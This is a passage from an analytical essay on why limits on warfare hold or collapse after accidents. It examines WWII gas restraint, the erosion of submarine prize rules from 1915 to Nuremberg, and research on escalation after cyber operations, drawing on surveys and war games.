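Legro contrasts this silence with Britain's response to the stray bombs on London in 1940. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Germany had not used gas at Bari, so the Allies had no breach to avenge. The person most determined to keep the secret was also a politician, Churchill, who had ordered the reply to the bombs on London. Still, the Allies had a pretext if they wanted one, because people at Bari suspected that the Germans had dropped the gas until someone recovered a bomb casing with American markings from the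 harbour.

The secrecy also fits the security dilemma better than the table suggests. In EuropeNow's review of *Holding Their Breath* (2024), Marion Girard Dorsey's book on Allied planning for gas warfare, the historian Richard Overy explains that preparing to retaliate could backfire. If Germany learned that the Allies were stockpiling gas, it might conclude that they meant to use it, and so strike first. The Allies had shipped the bombs to Italy to help deter Germany from using gas, but they had to hide them to avoid provoking a German gas attack.

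### Anzio and the last weeks of the war

At Anzio, south of Rome, a German shell hit an Allied depot that held chemical munitions, and a cloud of gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander immediately told his German counterpart that the release was an accident. The German officer believed him, although a trick would have put his troops at a disadvantage.

This is the clearest of these examples of one side explaining an accident and the other accepting the explanation, but it is also the least well supported. Legro takes it from a 1968 book in which Lord Ritchie-Calder, who had worked on political warfare at the British Foreign Office, recalled the incident. Legro dates it to 1943, but the Allies did not land at Anzio until January 1944. Without a message or unit record to support it, the story can illustrate the theory but adds little evidence for it.

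The German documents from 1945 are better evidence. As Allied armies closed in, the German high command ordered troops to move chemical weapons rather than destroy them, so that no release could give the enemy a pretext. It gave these weapons top priority for scarce transport. On 18 April an accident at a depot in central Germany contaminated the surrounding 20 kilometres. The armed forces then recommended that Germany stop moving the stocks and tell the Allies where they were. Hitler vetoed the proposal, but neither side used gas.

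As it collapsed, the German army offered to reveal its gas stockpiles to the enemy, which is hard to explain if all armed forces push for escalation. Legro cites a historian who suggests that Hitler may even have ordered gas attacks in the final weeks and that officers did not carry them out. If so, the military directly restrained the political leadership.

### Fear, usefulness or culture

In most of these incidents gas escaped from storage, or may not have been used at all. Only Jaslo and the Soviet reports of 1941 required a government to decide whether to answer an apparent gas attack on its own troops. Both times the victim was a German army advancing quickly.

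Overy offers the simplest alternative to Legro's theory. He points out that Germany and its allies knew their enemies had gas, and were presumably afraid of retaliation. In 1943 and 1944 the RAF added to its stocks of gas bombs and drew up a list of German cities to attack if Germany used gas first. Fear is also a recorded motive in several of the incidents. Churchill worried that gas would be used on England, and Halder worried about starting a gas war. A government that fears retaliation has as much reason to hush up an accident as one whose army dislikes the weapon.

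Legro answers that culture shaped the fear. In 1942 the British army chose to ignore reports of Japanese gas attacks in China, because retaliation might have exposed India to gas attacks too. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, yet the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence. Their refusal is not a good test of Legro's argument, because India was not the only worry. It came in June 1944, three weeks after the Normandy landings, when Germany could still have used gas against the invasion or against London. The evidence of Japanese gas attacks may also have been weaker than Legro suggests. He writes that the reports left little doubt, while Overy says that the Allies had no firm proof at the time, although historians now know that Japan did occasionally use gas.

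Fear of retaliation does less well at explaining why both sides bombed cities but did not use gas. They expected retaliation for the bombing, but went ahead. Overy calls this a paradox and thinks people dreaded gas for reasons that are still unclear. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, also find that fear of retaliation cannot by itself explain why chemical weapons were not used, and they add moral norms to the explanation. Moral restraint was also limited. American bombers killed 80,000 people in one night in Tokyo, and Overy thinks Britain and the United States might have used gas if they had considered it necessary.

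Gas may not have been very useful, though some evidence suggests otherwise. In July 1944 British planners argued that it might help to break through German lines if the advance in Italy or France stalled. The chiefs of staff, led by the RAF, did not want to give up part of their bomb loads for it. Legro sees the RAF's culture as one reason for this reluctance, since the bombing campaign was not achieving what its supporters had promised. But a commander with no particular feelings about gas might also have preferred weapons that crews already knew how to use.

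With the German army, usefulness and culture are even harder to separate. The army disliked gas largely for practical reasons, because it wanted to move fast. After 1943 it was mostly on the defensive, and gas could slow an attacker down. If usefulness had decided the matter, German interest in gas should have grown. Germany's continued restraint suggests either that the old beliefs persisted or that fear of retaliation also grew, because Allied bombers could now do far more damage to German cities than Germany could do in return.

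Legro may also be inferring a service's culture from the behaviour he wants to explain. He tries to avoid this by using doctrine, internal letters, plans, exercises and memoirs, many of them from before the war, but he still has to judge which beliefs were dominant. He treats supporters of strategic bombing in the German air force as a minority, whereas the historian Williamson Murray argues that the air force did emphasise it. The German navy was strongly attached to battleships as well as submarines. Each of Legro's judgements is defensible, but he made them knowing how the services had behaved in the war.

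In a critical survey of cultural theories in 1998, the political scientist Michael Desch raised the problem of measuring culture. Duffield, Farrell and colleagues replied in *Isms and Schisms* (1999) that theories based on power have the same difficulty. One standard definition of a state's power includes its population, territory, economy, military strength and political stability, without ranking them. John Duffield also noted that Desch accepted a role for culture where a state's external situation does not settle what it should do. An ambiguous accident often puts a government in that position, so even a sceptic has reason to take Legro's theory seriously in such cases.

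The small number of cases is a harder objection to answer. Seven rows about two countries in one war cannot establish a general rule, and the gas rows offer no contrast because neither Britain nor Germany had a service that wanted to use gas. A better test would need an army that favoured gas, an enemy able to reply in kind, and an accident between them. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, but both were fighting enemies much less able to retaliate, so the view that fear of retaliation produces restraint would explain those cases equally well.

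### What the theory predicts for a new technology

If Legro is right, a government's promises and written orders are a poor guide to what it will do after an accident, and what its organisations train for, reward and punish is a better one. German submarine captains went to sea in 1939 with orders to respect the rules, but they had been trained above all not to miss an opportunity. Germany sent the crews who mistakenly bombed London to the infantry, but barely rebuked the captain who sank the *Athenia*.

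A technology's newness is a poor guide to how an organisation will treat it. Armies had used gas extensively in the First World War, while the strategic bombing of cities was a much more radical change. Yet the RAF embraced bombing and had little interest in gas, because it favoured methods that suited its existing idea of how to win.

For a military cyber unit or an AI company, the relevant evidence would be which operations staff rehearse, what earns promotion, what gets funded, and what options are ready when leaders ask for a response. A unit that has built its plans and careers around breaking into rivals' systems should be quick to read an ambiguous intrusion as an attack, while one that works mainly on defence and repair should be readier to believe that a rival made a mistake. Testing this requires a record of the organisation's habits made before an accident happens. If a service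 favours a forbidden method but does not use a convenient accident to justify it, the theory has failed in that case.

Legro advises leaders who want to preserve a limit to "look inward" at their own organisations as well as outward at the enemy. He suggests that civilian experts with authority from the top of government should review operational plans in advance, because those plans narrow a leader's options before the leader has to choose. He doesn't expect this to be easy, since outsiders who spend four years in Washington and then leave sometimes struggle to get the military to follow explicit instructions, let alone change its beliefs.

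## The view that rules fail when keeping them costs too much

Both explanations so far begin with an accident and depend on how the injured side responds. A third is that a government in a long war will sooner or later drop a limit that denies it a large advantage or exposes its own forces to attack, whatever accident or enemy breach it cites at the time.

Lamberth and Scharre divide the conditions for successful arms control into desirability and feasibility. Desirability is the balance between a weapon's military value and its horribleness. Feasibility depends on whether the parties agree about what the limit covers, whether their forces can obey it, whether they can check on each other, and how many countries have to take part. A rule can fail because the forbidden act is too valuable or because obedience is too dangerous. Governments often misjudge both when a technology is new. In their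 account, the early rules on submarines and aircraft failed partly because the drafters wrongly predicted how these weapons would develop.

If this view is right, limits should collapse when states have more to gain by breaking them, whether or not an accident has just happened. Accidents should do little to weaken a rule when states lose little by keeping it. Submarine warfare is the best wartime test because Germany, Britain and the United States all abandoned the same rule, at different times and with different justifications.

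### What the rule demanded of a submarine

Naval powers had long followed prize law, which governed the capture of enemy merchant ships. According to Abbatiello's *Atlantic U-boat Campaign*, it required a warship to stop and search a merchant ship and account for the safety of its crew. In October 1914 the German submarine U-17 did roughly this when it stopped the British steamer *Glitra* off Norway, let the crew take to the lifeboats and then sank the ship. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, later versions of the rule counted lifeboats as a place of safety only if the sea was calm enough and either land or a ship able to take the people aboard was near.

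A cruiser could do all this at modest risk, since it had heavy guns and men to spare. A submarine had to surface, which meant giving up concealment, its main protection. On the surface it was slow and fragile, and a single shell hole could prevent it from diving again. It had no room for a merchant crew and few sailors to put aboard a captured ship. Lamberth and Scharre note that even a lightly armed merchant ship could threaten a submarine that followed the rules, and no treaty stopped merchant ships from carrying guns.

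The rule also burdened Germany more than Britain. Britain had the stronger surface fleet and could stop German trade without submarines, so it gave up little by following the rule. Germany could do serious damage to British trade only with submarines.

### Blockade, reprisal and the first campaign

The British navy set up a blockade far from the German coast and steadily widened the list of goods it would seize. *Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025) notes that neutral countries, including the United States, protested and that Britain ignored them. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around the British Isles a war zone and began sinking merchant ships there without warning, calling the campaign a reprisal for an illegal blockade. In March Britain announced, also as a reprisal, that it would stop all goods going to or from Germany.

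Germany's grievances were real, but it also had a military reason to attack merchant ships. By early 1915 the Royal Navy had largely stopped German surface ships from attacking trade. 1914-1918-online's *Submarines and Submarine Warfare* describes how submarines had done less against warships than German commanders had hoped. One sank three old British cruisers in September 1914, but most were too slow underwater to catch modern warships. That left merchant ships as the target. Accidents played no part in the decision to attack them. The blockade gave Germany both a reason to retaliate and a reason to value submarines more, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered.

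A government's use of the word "reprisal" is weak evidence of its motive. In his history *Execute Against Japan*, the American submarine officer Holwitt (2009) observes that unrestricted submarine warfare remained illegal before 1941 except in reprisal. A government that wanted to break the rule for any reason therefore had to claim that its enemy had broken the law first.

On 7 May 1915 a German submarine torpedoed the British liner *Lusitania* without warning and killed more than 1,100 people, 128 of them American. The United States protested strongly, and in June Germany secretly ordered its captains to spare large passenger liners, but on 19 August one of them sank another liner, the *Arabic*. Germany then promised Washington that its submarines would not sink liners without warning, and on 18 September it suspended its submarine campaign around Britain. Timewise Traveller's *The War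 at Sea* points out that the concession came from the government, not the naval high command.

Germany also had a fresh grievance. On the day the *Arabic* sank, the submarine U-27 had stopped a British steamer and was on the surface beside it. The *Baralong*, a British warship disguised as a merchant ship, approached under the American flag, raised the British one and opened fire. It sank the submarine, and its crew then killed the German survivors. Germany later demanded that Britain try the crew for murder. Yet Germany suspended its submarine campaign a month after the attack, even though the attack had also shown how dangerous it was for a submarine to surface near a merchant ship. If retaliation had governed German policy, the campaign should have become harsher.

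### The Sussex pledge and the decision of 1917

The navy tried again in early 1916. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, naval leaders cited the widespread arming of merchant ships, and the government agreed to a new unrestricted campaign that would still spare passenger liners. It began on 1 March with 52 submarines. On 24 March one of them torpedoed the passenger ferry *Sussex*. The United States threatened war, and on 24 April the German government ordered the navy to follow the prize rules. In May it gave Washington a formal promise, the Sussex pledge.

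Reinhard Scheer, who commanded the German battle fleet, recalled his submarines in disgust, evidently because he thought that attacking trade under the rules was not worth the risk. Results elsewhere suggest that he exaggerated. *Sussex Pledge* (De Santiago Ramos, 2015) reports that German submarines sank large amounts of shipping over the next six months without provoking a showdown with the United States. The prize rules made submarines less effective, but from October 1916 to January 1917 they still sank more than 300,000 tons a month, much of it under those rules.

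Germany's leaders came to think this was not enough. The potato harvest failed, and the hunger of the "Turnip Winter" followed. According to 1914-1918-online, the increasingly desperate government returned to the idea of unrestricted submarine warfare. In December 1916 Henning von Holtzendorff, the head of the naval staff, argued that sinking 600,000 tons a month would force Britain to make peace within five months, before American help could matter. Germany now had more than a hundred submarines, about twice as many as in the previous spring. Its leaders approved the campaign in January 1917 and began it on 1 February. The United States entered the war in April.

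This decision fits the cost view well. No recent accident prompted it, and the blockade that Germany again gave as its reason was more than two years old. Germany now had more submarines and stood to lose more if the war went on. Its leaders expected the breach to bring America into the war and went ahead anyway. Their five-month forecast was wrong, because Britain kept its imports moving, largely by gathering merchant ships into escorted convoys. A state can therefore abandon a limit for an advantage that exists mainly in its military staff's estimates.

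### The same rule again in 1936

After the war the naval powers restored the old rule almost unchanged. A submarine had to see to the safety of the people aboard a merchant ship before attacking it, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. The powers wrote this rule into the London Naval Treaty of 1930 and confirmed it in the London Protocol of November 1936, when most of the treaty was about to expire. *Submarine and Place of Safety* records that Germany was the first country to accept their invitation to join.

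Diplomats had already seen how hard the rule was to keep, but they renewed it without making it any easier. The treaties still did not forbid merchant ships to carry guns or radios, and Holwitt thinks this omission made the rule impossible for submarines to follow. Hyman Rickover, who later led the development of American nuclear submarines, similarly argued before the war that navies would have to abandon the rule whatever the treaties required, according to the Naval Submarine League's review of Holwitt's book.

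### The Athenia and the German slide

When the war began, Hitler gave strict orders to respect the Protocol. He hoped to keep Britain and America out of the war, and he remembered how the earlier campaign had damaged relations with both. On the evening of 3 September 1939, Joseph Lemp, the captain of U-30, torpedoed the *Athenia* about 250 miles north-west of Ireland. By Legro's count, 112 people died.

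Lemp said he had taken the liner for an armed warship because it was zigzagging without lights. Legro found neither claim to be true. The evening was clear, and the submarine had come within 800 yards, close enough to see that the ship had lifeboats and no guns. Hitler and his naval commander were convinced at first that no German submarine could have attacked the liner, and the navy later altered U-30's log to hide the attack.

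The burden of keeping the rules explains little about the sinking. Lemp had no sign that the *Athenia* had noticed his submarine, so he could have waited and checked at almost no risk. More importantly, Legro says that Lemp's mistake contributed to what followed. Britain took the attack as deliberate and responded with defensive measures, some of which violated the spirit of the Protocol. German submarine officers then used those measures to argue for unrestricted attacks.

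Some of the British measures predated the accident, however. The Navy Department Library's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*, condensed from a report by three American naval officers, describes Admiralty instructions from 1938 for merchant captains to resist capture and, if they could, destroy a submarine. From the first day of the war, British ships also had orders to report by radio any submarine they saw. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning would therefore have risked drawing aircraft and warships even if the *Athenia* had not been sunk.

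The same report traces the loosening of German orders step by step:

| Date | What Germany now allowed | Circumstance or justification |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September 1939 | Immediate attack on a ship that used its radio when ordered to stop | Britain announced on the same day that it would arm all its merchant ships |
| 29 October | Attack on passenger ships under escort | Both sides accepted that ships in convoy lost the right to a warning |
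| 17 November | Attack on armed passenger liners | The arming of merchant ships |
| 24 November | Neutral ships entered a "danger zone" around Britain at their own risk | The British blockade, and an American ban on its own ships entering the same waters |
| Winter 1939–40 | Secret attacks on neutral ships in coastal waters, disguised as mine explosions | None given at the time |
| February 1940 | Loss of protection for neutral ships bound for enemy ports | British blockade practices |

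The American officers compared the two navies to boxers, each expecting the other to strike the first foul blow and ready to answer it at once. They found some support for Germany's claim that it was retaliating. Three days after Britain announced that it would arm merchant ships, the Admiralty was planning to fit fast ones with depth charges, which are useful only against submarines. But the officers could not establish which side was retaliating against the other, and they judged that Germany was "both prepared and anxious to escape" from the rule. Retaliation explains the disguised attacks poorly, because a government that wants to punish or deter an enemy has no reason to make its attacks look like mine explosions.

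This view is weak here as well, because Germany gave up little by obeying the rule and yet had largely dropped it within weeks. Germany had only 26 ocean-going submarines, of which about a third could be at sea in the right place at any time. Karl Dönitz, who commanded them, thought he needed 300. According to Legro, the navy expected no significant strategic advantage from dropping the rule immediately. The danger to surfaced submarines and Hitler's failure to make peace explain the speed better than any hope of victory does. After Britain rejected his offer in October, Hitler had less reason to spare British ships. Passenger liners and neutral ships, whose loss might bring America into the war, kept some protection for longer.

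### The submarine that spared the Bremen

On 12 December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* at 2,000 yards. The submarine surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the law required. A German aircraft appeared and forced the submarine to dive, and the *Bremen* escaped. Legro writes that the liner was serving as a troopship, so the captain could legally have sunk it from underwater. In his patrol report the captain said he had considered himself bound by international law, which his superiors had stressed at the start of the war.

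The *Salmon*'s captain obeyed the rule even though doing so exposed the submarine to attack and meant losing a valuable target. Germany had largely stopped obeying it two months earlier. Legro explains the captain's obedience by the British navy's low regard for submarine attacks on trade. Someone who thinks rules fail when keeping them is too damaging would argue instead that Britain as a whole stood to lose little by obeying. British surface ships had already cleared much of Germany's merchant shipping from the seas, so submarines had few targets worth breaking the rule for.

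The two explanations lead to different expectations for the spring of 1940. When Germany invaded Norway in April, its troops and supplies had to cross waters where British surface ships could not safely operate. Britain then allowed its submarines to sink German ships there without warning. The targets had become more valuable, while the navy's beliefs about submarines had hardly had time to change. Reprisal explains the timing less well, because Britain acted about half a year after the German breaches, and Morrow usually found a much shorter gap between one side's first violation and the other's.

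### The American order of 7 December 1941

The United States had defended merchant ships' immunity from surprise attack for longer than any other power, and had gone to war over it in 1917, but its navy abandoned the principle within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet in the Philippines, ordered unrestricted warfare about two hours after the first strike. HistoryNet's review of *Execute Against Japan* records that Admiral Harold Stark, the navy's top officer, sent the general order at 5:52 p.m. Washington time: "Execute against Japan Unrestricted Air and Submarine Warfare."

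The US Navy prepared its order for unrestricted warfare against Japan months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, although issuing it on the day of the attack made it look like retaliation. In his review of Holwitt's book, Wisecup (2010), an American admiral, describes a Naval War College memorandum of March 1941 that recommended unrestricted submarine and air warfare against Japan. The General Board, a panel of senior officers that advised the navy, rejected the recommendation, but Stark, the chief of naval operations, kept the memorandum. He knew that the State Department would never consent, so he did not raise the question before the war. He wrote to Hart, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet, to tell him of his intentions, and another officer carried the same message to the Philippines in person.

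Japan had broken the rule first. Within minutes of the attack on Pearl Harbor, a Japanese submarine sank the *Cynthia Olson*, an unarmed American merchant ship. Holwitt says that this would have justified a reprisal, but that officials in Washington probably didn't know about it when they sent the order. Holwitt concludes that the decision was strategic rather than a reprisal. Japan was an island country that could not fight without imported oil and raw materials, and American planners had worked on a blockade for thirty years.

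Published American doctrine barred submarines from approaching a merchant ship sailing alone, even to search it, because the ship might carry guns. Submarines could make surprise attacks only on ships in convoy, troopships and ships that were clearly armed. Japan did not organise convoys systematically until March 1944, so most of its merchant ships sailed alone and would have been safe if American submarines had obeyed these instructions. Holwitt thinks a war on Japanese trade might then have been virtually impossible.

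Without the restriction, American submarines sank 1,113 merchant ships totaling nearly 4.8 million tons. Japan had begun the war with about 6.3 million tons. The planners could not be sure of this result. In 1942 many torpedoes failed to explode, and the submarines sank only 180 ships, about as many as the Germans sank in two months of that year. Still, unlike Holtzendorff, the planners had correctly identified the enemy's weakness before they acted.

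Legro's theory has more trouble explaining this case. American submarine crews had trained to fight warships, and Richard Voge, a submarine commander, wrote that the new orders were as startling as the Japanese attack. If a service does in war what it has practised, these crews should have kept to the rule. But the officers who planned the war had their own tradition, centred on strangling Japan's economy, and the theory would give the right answer if applied to them.

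The navy already had strategic reasons to order unrestricted submarine warfare, but earlier breaches and anger reduced resistance to the order. Holwitt thinks that the German campaign in the Atlantic, which President Roosevelt had condemned, made an American one seem permissible. After Pearl Harbor, few submariners had moral doubts. One recalled asking who could have qualms about killing Japanese after a sneak attack. Among the cases here, this is the clearest example of a limit that was abandoned without an accident and with retaliation as only a minor cause.

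The navy found no new limit to replace the old one. When the submarine captain Slade Cutter asked whether he should keep sinking small fishing boats, his admiral told him to let his conscience be his guide. Some captains spared such boats and others destroyed them. In January 1943 Dudley Morton of the *Wahoo* had his crew fire on survivors of a Japanese transport in the water, many of whom turned out to be Indian prisoners of war. Nobody disciplined him. Schelling described this difficulty for enemies who give up a clear limit before they have settled on another.

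### Dönitz at Nuremberg

After the war, an international tribunal at Nuremberg tried the surviving German leaders and found that Dönitz had violated the Protocol of 1936, as CIMSEC's *Sinking the “Fellowship of the Sea”* explains. It sentenced him to ten years in prison on all the charges it upheld. The judges objected to the sinking of neutral ships without warning in the declared zones and to his orders not to rescue survivors. They did not hold his attacks on armed British merchant ships against him, which suggests they saw that the rule made little sense once the ships it protected were armed.

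Even for those breaches, the judges added nothing to the sentence, because the Allies had behaved in much the same way. Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American Pacific Fleet, confirmed in writing that his submarines had fought an unrestricted war. Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz* calls this the only case in which the tribunal accepted the defence that the accuser had done the same thing. Dönitz's lawyer argued instead that the question was what the Protocol meant in a war of this kind, and that both navies had acted lawfully under it.

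No government has repealed the rule, but by the signs of norm erosion it no longer works as a limit. The American navy reissued its legal instructions in 1944 with the rule still in them, more than two years after it had stopped following it. In 1994 a group of legal and naval experts produced the San Remo Manual, a restatement of the law of war at sea, which treated the Protocol as still in force. They made the rule easier to obey by allowing a submarine to attack an enemy merchant ship on sight if the ship sails in a military convoy, carries weapons that could damage a warship or transports military materials. Holwitt doubts that a modern captain would surface to search even the remaining ships, and Nimitz expected the United States to fight the same way again.

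### Why restraint came back after the Lusitania

Germany's return to restraint in September 1915 is the hardest case for the view that governments break rules when keeping them becomes too burdensome. Surfacing beside a merchant ship was no safer for a submarine than it had been in February, and the *Baralong* incident had just shown that it could be fatal. The blockade had also tightened. On this view, Germany should have kept breaking the rule. Instead it returned to restraint then and again in 1916, holding back for about nine months after the Sussex pledge.

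Breaking the rule had become more dangerous because the United States might enter the war. A defender of this view can count that danger too, and so explain why Germany gave way while it feared America more than it valued the extra sinkings, and stopped giving way when it no longer did. But this makes the explanation much less definite. The claim is now that governments break limits when they expect to gain overall, and almost any decision fits that if a historian can add up the gains and losses afterwards. Testing the claim would require estimating both from documents written before the decision. Holtzendorff's memorandum and the American planning papers allow this to some extent, but the German orders of autumn 1939 are harder to interpret.

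The American threat also depended partly on the rule. Washington objected far more strongly to German submarines than to the British blockade, though it considered both unlawful, because the submarines killed people whom the law was supposed to protect. Each shocking incident made the norm more dangerous for Germany to break. The attacks on the *Lusitania*, the *Arabic* and the *Sussex* therefore strengthened restraint, rather than eroding it as the usual story of accident and collapse would suggest. The injured party was a powerful neutral that did not strike back in kind and could offer to stay out of the war, which Germany wanted. In December 1941 no such neutral remained to restrain the United States.

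People in the same government also disagreed about whether a rule was worth what they lost by keeping it. In 1916 the German government thought peace with America was worth sinking fewer ships, but Scheer did not. In 1941 Stark expected the State Department to refuse if he asked, so he didn't ask, and Wisecup reports no documents showing that the country's political leaders took part in the decision. Whether a rule lasts may depend more on who judges the losses than on how large they are.

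## The view that rivals usually contain accidents

Studies of how restraint collapses naturally focus on cases where it did. Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* warns that analysts who look only at wars, and ignore the quarrels states settle, will misjudge their rivals. War is ruinous, so governments have strong reasons to avoid it and to limit it once it starts. If so, most accidents should lead to little escalation, because leaders on both sides can see the danger.

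Lin-Greenberg (2024) argues in the *Foreign Affairs* article *Wars are not accidents* that military incidents rarely drag states into wars nobody wants. Few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. Leaders decide whether and how to answer a rival's move, and they often look for a way to calm things down.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 fits this argument well, because each side suffered an accident at the other's hands within hours and neither retaliated. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval. American officials had planned to bomb the missile site responsible if this happened, but President Kennedy held off. The same day, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not treat the plane as a nuclear bomber, though he complained that it could be mistaken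 for one.

Lin-Greenberg's two recent examples are weaker, partly because neither began with an accident. In January 2024 a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers. The United States bombed the militias and Iranian forces in Iraq and Syria but did not strike Iran itself. In April 2024 Iran fired hundreds of drones and missiles at Israel, which answered with a small strike. That exchange also broke a limit, since Iran had never before openly attacked Israel from its own territory. The two governments contained the exchange but did not restore the limit. They traded larger strikes that October and fought a twelve-day war in June 2025.

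Some wars do follow an accident. Pottinger and Turpin (2024), writing about a possible conflict over Taiwan, argue that a military accident may serve as a pretext for war but not as its cause. That is plausible, but it makes the view that rivals usually contain accidents hard to refute, because leaders who step back can be said to have contained the accident and leaders who go to war can be said to have wanted to. A fairer test needs many incidents, including forgotten ones.

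### What the record of cyber operations shows

Cyber operations, in which one state spies on, disrupts or damages another's computer systems, come closest to providing such a record. They also seem prone to misunderstanding, because malicious code can spread beyond its target, and a government that finds an intruder in its networks may not know whether the intruder came to spy or to prepare an attack. In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), Buchanan and Cunningham describe the case that worries analysts most, in which a state discovers during a crisis that its rival has entered the networks controlling its nuclear weapons. Yet they report that studies of real incidents, surveys and simulations have found little correlation between cyber attacks and escalation.

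Much of the evidence on real incidents comes from the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, a record of known operations between pairs of rival states begun by the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness. Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen used it in *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), a study for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government. They counted 272 operations from 2000 to 2016. Only 89, about a third, drew a cyber reply within a year. Of those replies, 54 were minor, such as defacing a website, and 25 were more serious American counter-operations against Russia and China. Only ten other operations, under 4 per cent of the total, drew a more serious reply.

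The replies also tended to match the severity of the original operation or fall below it. This is very different from the quick replies Morrow found in wartime. The comparison is imperfect, because most of the cyber operations took place in peacetime and many were espionage, which states have long tolerated from each other. The dataset also misses replies that stayed secret. A state that answers a cyber operation with sanctions or criminal charges has still retaliated, though not in kind.

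Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes a second version of the dataset, which runs to 2020 and contains 433 incidents. *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023) gives the number as 429. Of the 433 incidents, 61 per cent were espionage, 28 per cent were simple disruption and about 11 per cent were attacks that degraded or destroyed systems. The researchers rated severity from one to ten, where ten means an operation that directly causes mass death, and no incident scored above six.

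Part of the explanation may be that cyber weapons are poor tools for escalation. Borghard and Lonergan (2019) point out that a state that wants to reply may not have a suitable way into the right system. Even if it does, the effects are uncertain and often limited, and an attack lets the victim find and close the flaw it used. They also think a military reply is unlikely, since few cyber operations do enough harm to justify one.

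If that is right, calm in cyberspace is weaker evidence of leaders' prudence than it seems. Governments give up little by leaving a weak weapon unused, and Valeriano and Jensen themselves write that restraint has prevailed mainly because aggressive tactics are ineffective.

### What people choose in surveys and games

In 2019 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that differed in method but had comparable effects. Respondents were less willing to support retaliation with force when the attack was a cyber attack. In *Responding to Uncertainty* (2023), Hedgecock and Sukin consider the reason unclear, since people have similar psychological reactions to cyber and conventional terrorism.

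Other surveys have also found public support for restraint. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reported a survey of 800 people in which about 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent preferred a mild diplomatic or economic step, and 18 per cent wanted an offensive reply. In December 2020, hackers were found to have entered American government networks through software made by the company SolarWinds. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* then reported a poll of 2,500 Americans in which more than 57 per cent preferred a non-offensive response. But SolarWinds was an espionage operation, and Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, find that Americans support retaliation in kind and become more willing to escalate as damage and deaths increase.

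Valeriano and Jensen also tested the idea with a crisis game. They gave 400 people, about half of them students and a quarter military personnel, briefing papers on a confrontation between two fictional nuclear powers. Half the participants could choose cyber responses as well as diplomatic, military and economic ones. Within both groups, half believed that the rival was already using cyber operations, which made four groups of 100.

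| Rival using cyber operations? | Cyber responses available? | Preferred to de-escalate | Preferred a proportional response | Preferred to escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 41 | 51 | 5 |
| Yes | No | 44 | 46 | 3 |
| No | Yes | 57 | 35 | 7 |
| No | No | 28 | 67 | 5 |

The remaining participants were undecided. Only 20 of the 400 wanted to escalate, and having cyber options made little difference to that. Participants with cyber options were more likely to prefer de-escalation, but only when the rival wasn't already using cyber operations. When it was, 41 participants with cyber options preferred to de-escalate, compared with 44 without them. An accident in cyberspace would usually put a government in this second situation, where having cyber options didn't increase the preference for de-escalation.

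A real crisis in June 2019 looks much like the game. Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, saying it had entered Iranian airspace, which the United States denied. President Trump suggested in public that an Iranian officer had made a mistake, approved air strikes and then called them off. American forces instead launched a cyberattack on computer systems that Iran had used to plan attacks on oil tankers, which let Washington respond without killing anyone. Trump might have called off the air strikes even without the cyber option.

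The newest of these experiments is less reassuring. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) asked 735 cadets at the US Military Academy how to respond to an attack that caused casualties among American soldiers and civilians in Somalia. They varied whether the attack was cyber or armed, and whether the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran or a group with no named sponsor. After cyber attacks, 40.7 per cent of cadets chose to escalate, compared with 5.0 per cent after armed attacks.

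Much of that gap comes from how the researchers defined escalation. They counted a reply as escalation if it was more overt than the attack, meaning that it answered a cyber attack with armed force or a proxy's attack with a strike on the state behind it. A cadet responding to an armed attack by the Iranian army had no more overt option, and so could not escalate. Sukin and Hedgecock therefore compared the results with what random choices would produce. When an Iranian-sponsored group carried out a cyber attack, 54 per cent of cadets escalated, against 43 per cent expected by chance. When the same group carried out an armed attack, 9 per cent did, against 29 per cent expected by chance. The effect is therefore real, but smaller than it appears from the headline figures.

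The cadets still responded more mildly to cyber attacks overall, and fewer of them wanted to use armed force against Iran itself, which agrees with Kreps and Schneider. But a third wanted to answer a cyber attack with armed force, so responding to a cyber attack this way was far from unthinkable. The imagined attack was also much deadlier than real cyber operations have been, which suggests that low damage, more than anything special about computers, has kept those operations from escalating so far.

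### Why a crisis may be different

Almost all the reassuring evidence comes from relatively calm periods. Healey and Jervis, in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), argue that cyber operations may relieve pressure in such periods but worsen a crisis. A government that expects war has more reason to read an intrusion as the start of an attack, and more to gain from striking first.

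Michael Fischerkeller, who helped develop the case for a more active American cyber policy, makes a similar distinction in the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*. He thinks day-to-day cyber campaigns can hold back an opponent without risking escalation. But no two nuclear-armed states of comparable strength have used cyber operations against each other during a military crisis, and he finds no research that justifies confidence that doing so would be safe. His caution carries some weight because he supports frequent operations in peacetime.

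*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) explored the most dangerous case in a game with 580 players. Confidence that they could disable the rival's nuclear systems encouraged players to attack its nuclear forces more aggressively. Fear that the rival might have tampered with their own systems was less dangerous, and did not lead them to use nuclear weapons early. But some players who had this fear favoured delegating or automating the decision to launch. That would leave less opportunity for anyone to notice a mistake, and step-by-step containment depends on leaders having that opportunity.

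### Stuxnet and the errors of a secret weapon

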